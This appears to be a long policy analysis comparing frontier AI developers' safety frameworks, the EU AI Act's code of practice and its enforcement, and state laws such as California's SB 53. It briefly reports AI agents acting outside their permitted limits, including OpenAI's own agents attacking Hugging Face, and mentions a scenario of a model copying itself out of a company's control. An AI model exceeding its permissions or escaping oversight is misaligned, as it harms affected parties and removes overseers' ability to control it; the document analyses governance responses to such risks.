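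OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No government could penalise a company for breaking these promises, and some signatories missed the deadline. METR's 2025 comparison of published frameworks covered 12 companies. European Union rules and California's SB 53 have since made frameworks a legal requirement for the largest developers.

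### From a threat to a release decision

METR found that most frameworks set capability thresholds, explain how the company will test for them, protect the model from theft and restrict what users can do with it, and name who is accountable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published technical reports on the same steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led from Oxford, reports that the frameworks increasingly share this structure but often differ in terminology and in how companies carry out each step.

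A developer first names a threat. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) covers the threat that an AI model helps someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for this threat is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, a weapon of this type that could cause catastrophic damage.

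Next, the developer tests the model, trying to draw out the best it can do, because a determined attacker would. If a model answers a hard laboratory question correctly 20% of the time, and each try is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who asks once will probably see a failure. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that some of its first-year tests left out basic techniques of this kind.

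If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer applies safeguards. Anthropic planned four layers for ASL-3:

- limits on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers that screen requests and answers while the model is writing
- slower checks afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get users past the other layers

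The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any filters.

The final step is deciding whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

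### The same result under three policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people without expert skills make biological weapons, but they word it differently. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 text with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
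|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | People with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| What the company must do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Approve a written safety case before release |

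Suppose a trial finds that biology graduates write a workable plan for making a known pathogen in 30% of attempts with a new model, 25% with last year's model and 5% with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's framework uses 2021 as the baseline, so its staff would see a gain of 25 percentage points and probably treat the model as High. Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold, so its staff could compare the new model with last year's and would then have to decide whether a gain of five points is "significant". Google DeepMind's threshold concerns expected harm, so its staff would also have to estimate how many people would try and how much harm they would do. None of the three companies gives a numerical cutoff.

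In 2025 these differences were mostly hard to see because the companies acted cautiously. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, although neither company had firm proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the company's own threshold.

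The policies differ much more at the next level up. If a model connected to laboratory robots made a known, legally controlled virus from start to finish without human help, OpenAI's 2025 text would class this ability as Critical and require the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers only novel weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and so let a well-funded team develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. The virus in this example is not novel, so Anthropic's biological thresholds would only require the company to maintain its existing protections. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had no second biological threshold.

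### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The NRC, by comparison, takes public comments before it adopts a new edition of the boiler code.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area, its tests had not been designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), a safety buffer the policy required. The October 2024 version of the policy lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold figure. Both changes were sensible, because rushing made the tests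 worse and nobody could measure the buffer with confidence. But Anthropic itself judged its lapses harmless and then relaxed the requirements it had missed.

A change in 2025 looks worse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the company first applied ASL-3. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Anthropic may well be right, but narrowing a requirement so soon before having to meet it gives outsiders little reason to think that the requirement binds the company.

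The policy has also become less specific. The 2023 version named tests and numerical margins. The 2024 version called for a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and the 2026 versions call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. US nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, from judging each application separately to writing detailed rules. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

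### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its pledge not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Its main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

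The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help design novel biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is enough to stop most attacks by leading state hackers. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats.

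Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have good protections and its own are worse. A model's ability to help design a new pandemic pathogen would not by itself trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

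Anthropic did add disclosure requirements. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and get an outside review when a report on its most capable models leaves out important information. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. It compared the system with the efforts of outsiders in its reward programme.

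Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The old pledge was indeed less strict than its reputation suggested. Version 2.2 of the policy let the company use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if it could not immediately provide the safeguards a model required.

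The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far Anthropic had broken its promises, and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them. This criticism is harder to answer by citing a revision clause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. A company that gains staff and goodwill from its promises loses trust when it withdraws one, even if it reserved the right to do so.

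Anthropic deals with legal requirements in a separate document, its "frontier compliance framework." According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold on which its remaining promises depend. Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. If capability normally grows each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute, a doubled pace means two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic had redefined the threshold in April and July, and admits that it has been difficult to turn into a usable test.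 In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify those models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He presented the steps as voluntary and said that no safety incident had caused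 the training delay. They are evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, but its policy contains no 14-day rule, and the company can shorten the wait at any time.

### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI's written rule was stricter. Its April 2025 framework classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

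On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tied urgent work on monitoring and containment to the early evidence on Astra and to an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

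OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said this required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The measures included stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (copies saved during training) and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

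The framework had some effect. OpenAI disclosed the problem while it was still uncertain, interrupted valuable work and added protections that it might otherwise have postponed. But only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. The 2025 text contained no Critical standard for the new safeguards, so outsiders could not judge from it whether OpenAI had done enough to resume. OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model, chose the safeguards and decided they were adequate, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its aircraft is safe.

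### Early drafts and their critics

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them through use, as they do with software. (He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.) He reasoned that nobody could study how a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction until such a model existed, when the danger might already be serious, and that mature risk management could take decades. He therefore wanted critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they listed and resolved open questions.

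Anthropic does well on the first of Karnofsky's tests. It issued nine versions of its framework in less than three years, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. Some revisions fixed mistakes, such as the rushed testing schedule. But companies get less feedback on a safety framework than on software. Customers quickly notice when an app stops working, but people exposed to a small risk of catastrophe see nothing when a company weakens a safeguard. The company does notice when a safeguard is expensive or slows its work, so without outside pressure, revisions will tend to remove such safeguards whether or not they were useful.

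Ziosi and colleagues compared five company frameworks with international risk-management standards. They found that the frameworks often left out basics such as what counts as a risk, why a company chose its thresholds, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards require top management to take responsibility, a separate body to oversee it, and the company to provide enough resources. Most frameworks were vague about resources or did not mention them. But the standards are abstract and predate today's general-purpose models. The frameworks were ahead of the standards in some respects, such as outside testing and, at some companies, channels for reporting serious incidents.

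Later versions of Anthropic's framework addressed several of these criticisms. In its risk reports, Anthropic must now assess the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Version 3.0 set a trigger for outside review, version 3.2 let the trust request one, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction. The framework still doesn't link test results to risk, since it attaches no probability to "significantly help". Ziosi and colleagues also wanted companies to specify in advance which results would lead them to stop development or withhold a model. Version 3.0 moved further from the standards by making this much less clear.

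Even a rigorous framework would govern only one company. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks focus on preventing harm and barely cover what developers, governments and infrastructure operators should do together if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself. The frameworks have no clear trigger for that case, so the organisations involved might first discuss it during the emergency.

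Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. This would be more useful than another set of separate promises. However, a public authority would need considerable power to collect the bond, and companies would have reason to file vague plans.

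Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay take other developers into account, but they do not provide a joint emergency plan. They also depend on information that Anthropic expects it will often lack, because competitors keep their safeguards and unreleased models secret. The promise to match competitors' protections applies only if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, so Anthropic is released from it if even one of them cannot.

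## The European Union's code of practice

Anthropic can change its safety policy whenever its board agrees. Developers lost some of that freedom in the European Union on August 2, 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The 2024 Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. But lawmakers did not say how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are enough.

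The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

### Two routes from duty to detail

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the Article 55 duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

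The details can come from harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives models and high-risk AI systems that follow it a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements the standard covers.

For general-purpose models, Article 56 provides for a code of practice, which Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. This is a weaker benefit than a presumption of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission can therefore find that a developer broke the law despite keeping every commitment in the code, without first having to rebut a presumption. A developer that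 follows neither a standard nor the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that opts out of one chapter of the code loses these advantages for that chapter only.

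If nobody had produced an adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. This gave developers a reason to cooperate, because they might have liked the Commission's rules less.

### Thirteen chairs and nearly a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting. It appointed 13 unpaid, independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them researchers in computer science or AI governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Other groups covered systemic risk assessment, governance inside companies, and transparency and copyright.

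An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on September 30, 2024. Developers, academics, civil society groups and other companies could comment, but the chairs wrote the text. Unlike an ISO committee, they did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

They published a 36-page first draft on November 14 and a 66-page second draft five weeks later. The second draft attached "key performance indicators" to the commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on March 11 with 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the chairs gave participants until March 30 to respond. The final version came out on July 10, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments and no performance indicators.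 The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives judged the code adequate on August 1, one day before the duties took effect.

Twenty-six companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's undated web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list. All these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

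### Complaints about access and weaker text

*The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), mentions "heated discussions" over the code, some of them about who could talk to the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access. The AI Office had invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Everyone else could send written comments and attend plenary meetings, where few people got to speak.

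One of the chairs later defended the workshops by pointing out that Article 56 invites developers to take part in the drafting and other groups only to support it. The chair added that developers must carry out the duties and know the technology best, and that any other group could ask the chairs for a meeting. These are good reasons to consult developers, but they do little to justify doing it in private. The chairs signed a promise not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so outsiders cannot trace which changes followed which conversations.

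Critics also objected that the text had become weaker. The March draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protecting fundamental rights voluntary. One legal argument for the change was that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. In the final text, developers must look for risks to fundamental rights but need not treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case. Leading members of the Parliament then said the code "retains core protections" despite "intense lobbying".

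The change matters little for catastrophic risk, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were on the compulsory list throughout. Removing the performance indicators matters more, because they would have given an inspector something specific to check.

### How a developer applies the safety chapter

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Suppose a developer that has signed the chapter plans to release a new model in Europe on October 1, 2026.

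**Framework.** The developer must approve a safety framework by September 17. It sets out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and an estimate of when a future model will exceed the highest tier the developer's models have reached. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and explain every change.

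**Identifying risks.** The developer must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also search for others and write scenarios of how each might come about.

**Analysis.** The developer then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenarios, which addresses the weakness Anthropic admitted its early tests had. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But the estimate can be a number or just a word, such as "moderate".

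To decide whether to proceed, the developer compares the results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin in case tests are flawed, the model later improves or safeguards fail. Each tier must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

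**Safeguards.** The code lists examples of safety measures, such as filtering requests or limiting access to approved users, and leaves the choice to the developer. The security requirements are more specific. Developers must protect the model against a theft attempt by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They must also protect it against insiders, including senior staff. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own ASL-3 requirement two months before the code came out. The listed security measures include multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and a register of every device that stores the model. A developer can replace any of them with another that achieves the same aim. The security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

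**Model report.** By October 1 the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, states what would invalidate the justification and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send most of the report up to 15 business days late, by October 22, but must still submit its reasons for proceeding without delay. The public gets a summary at most. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months.

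**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Any model released before July 10, 2025, can serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second exception applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty, but the code does not specify how much to allow.

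After releasing a model, the developer monitors how people use it and gives outside evaluators free access for further research. It has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the code, each developer chooses its own test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each judge the biology trial imagined in the previous section by a different test. All three could treat the same ability differently and still follow the code, provided that each could justify its approach.

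The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning. It could argue that "significantly help" is not a measurable tier, that the safety margin is too small, or that the developer's tests fall short of the state of the art. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, and under Article 93 the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. But unlike aviation regulators, the AI Office has no official risk level to compare with the developer's choice. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as best, so the industry also helps set the benchmark for judging its members.

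Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* offers a good test for such a rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company by something other than the company's own choices. The code passes this test for several steps, since an official can check whether the developer assessed all four compulsory risks, hired outside evaluators, encrypted the model and sent the report on time. It fails for the decision on which everything else depends, which is whether the remaining danger is low enough. The code is therefore mostly management-based, with some prescriptive rules on security.

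Still, the code is stricter than a company's own policy in one important respect, because its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk makes no exception for what competitors do. Competitors' actions were Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Anthropic could write a lenient definition of "acceptable", but it would have to defend that definition to an authority that can fine it.

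### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce developers' duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

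The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named these developers, but they include some of the most advanced. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material. In October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, though it said the replies were about safety and security. A request does not establish that a company broke the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office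 can evaluate the model.

The Commission sharpened its tone in September, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Carrying out that threat would take technical evidence. A new scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Both investments are sensible, because the AI Office will need technical knowledge to reject a developer's safety case, just as NRC engineers could reject part of the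 boiler code because they understood welds. The office also has to work quickly, since the code lets a developer deliver its report on the day it releases the model, and millions of people may already be using the model when officials start reading.

### Why the formal standards ran late

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or public benefits, rely on technical standards rather than a code of practice. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by the end of April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed that date and then an August 2025 deadline.

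Part of the delay arose because the Commission made its request while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the committee was working from requirements that could change. The committee also could not simply copy international standards. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and, that December, a standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). Those texts mainly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

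The subject matter also made consensus hard to reach. Just Security notes that the Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and open to human oversight, and asks what a company should do if people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. Engineers cannot answer that by measurement alone. The article also blames scarce funding and industry participants, who have an incentive to keep specifications loose. As an example of the damage a missing standard can do, it cites the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. No published standard set an acceptable error rate for the algorithm.

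By October 2025, 29 months after the request, JTC 21 had put one draft standard, on quality management, out for public comment. That month, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish delayed drafts and to let a standard skip the final vote if it did well in the public consultation. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, which would have left companies little or no time to adopt them before their duties were due to begin.

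In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission ruled one out. In November it proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as a main reason. The resulting law moved most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Industry pressure also contributed to the delay, but the late standards made the original dates hard to defend.

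The Commission originally wanted the duties to start sooner if the standards were ready sooner. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This was wise because, under the Commission's plan, companies with employees on the committee could have postponed their own duties, up to a final deadline, by working slowly.

No such delay affected the duties for general-purpose models, because the code was ready. By early 2026 the Commission had not yet asked CEN and CENELEC to write a harmonised standard for those models, so the code may serve as a stopgap for years. The Commission expects a review of the code at least every two years.

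### What standards bodies are good for

Drawing on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, Roberts and Ziosi recommend in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that bodies such as ISO handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well. For "leading-edge" problems, they recommend that these bodies work with newer, faster institutions that write detailed specifications. The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures and broad international membership, but said that few companies adopt their AI standards. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, which some companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use. One reason for the low uptake is that industry groups and government AI institutes publish competing guidance.

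Their evidence comes from a different problem, bias in language models, and they do not claim that it applies to every area. Marta Ziosi also helped write the EU code as a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, so she has a stake in the faster kind of institution.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) are more confident in private standards. They argue that voluntary standards from open, consensus-based bodies are the best realistic option for governing AI. Such standards draw on the people who know the technology, adapt faster than legislation, work across borders and can compete with one another. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies can ignore voluntary standards, that industry can capture the committees, and that smaller groups struggle to take part. But they think better committee rules and government support can reduce these problems, and they warn against rejecting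 a workable arrangement for falling short of an unattainable ideal.

The European experience counts against Mueller and Yoo's claim about speed. The code's chairs finished the text just over nine months after the opening meeting, while JTC 21 took 29 months to get one draft to public comment. Mueller and Yoo could fairly answer that JTC 21 was working at a government's request, that its work covered rights as well as engineering, and that their comparison is with legislation. But independent experts wrote the code after wide consultation, under a law that applies whether or not a company signs, so it is neither legislation nor a consensus standard. Mueller and Yoo say little about this third option because they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation.

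They also rely on the success of standards for the internet and mobile phones, which is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Companies adopt a common internet protocol because their products won't connect without it. Roberts and Ziosi point out that standards against harm to others usually need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. A model with weak protection against bioweapons misuse still works well for nearly all paying users. Under a purely voluntary standard, Meta could have refused with no further obligation, but because the Act backs the code, Meta has to show that its own approach is adequate.

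The case for Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour is better but incomplete. A faster institution produced a usable text, but partly by leaving out the hardest content. The chairs did not specify how much help with a pathogen is too much, or how strong a filter must be. Nine months would not have been enough to settle those questions, and a faster committee cannot make up for the lack of good measurements.

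Their distinction is most useful within the code. Encryption, access control and software updates are well understood and have established security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001. CEN and CENELEC could adapt these standards to AI developers fairly soon, and a developer that followed the adapted versions would gain a presumption of conformity for that part of its duties. They have nothing comparable to adapt for biological risk tiers, so the AI Office will have to judge each developer's tiers case by case, much as the early nuclear regulators judged each reactor.

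## State laws in California, Illinois and New York

California, Illinois and New York each require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Office can argue that a developer has accepted too much risk, but these state laws give officials no clear power to do the same. The states differ mainly in who checks that developers follow their frameworks.

### What SB 53 makes binding

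In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. State Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" a list of subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

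The word "approaches" is weak enough that a developer could probably satisfy that item by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted little of it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves each developer to decide what likelihood of such an incident is acceptable.

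California can penalise a developer that fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, makes materially false statements about the risk from its models, or doesn't report a serious incident. The Attorney General enforces the law (California Governor's Office, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion.

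Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its models every six months for their ability to help with biological weapons. If the developer waits nine months, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If it first changes the interval to a year, it only has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General cannot object that the original six-month interval was too long.

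SB 53 is therefore a management-based rule. It is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which doesn't require firms to carry out their plans, but it has no list of security measures like the European code's. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since the company can be fined for breaking any specific promise it makes. That may help explain why Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its main safety policy.

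An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators removed that requirement, so the Attorney General must now learn of violations from developers' own reports, whistleblowers, or something going wrong.

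### Private regulators that compete for customers

Some policy thinkers wanted private organisations to write the kind of detailed requirements that SB 53 lacks. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every developer must choose one and buy oversight from it. The regulators write the technical rules and compete to find cheaper ways to reach those outcomes. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

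In 2025, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House later that year, proposed a voluntary version. Government-licensed private bodies would set standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm from other people's misuse of their models. Ball worried that judges and juries without the necessary technical knowledge would otherwise make AI policy one lawsuit at a time.

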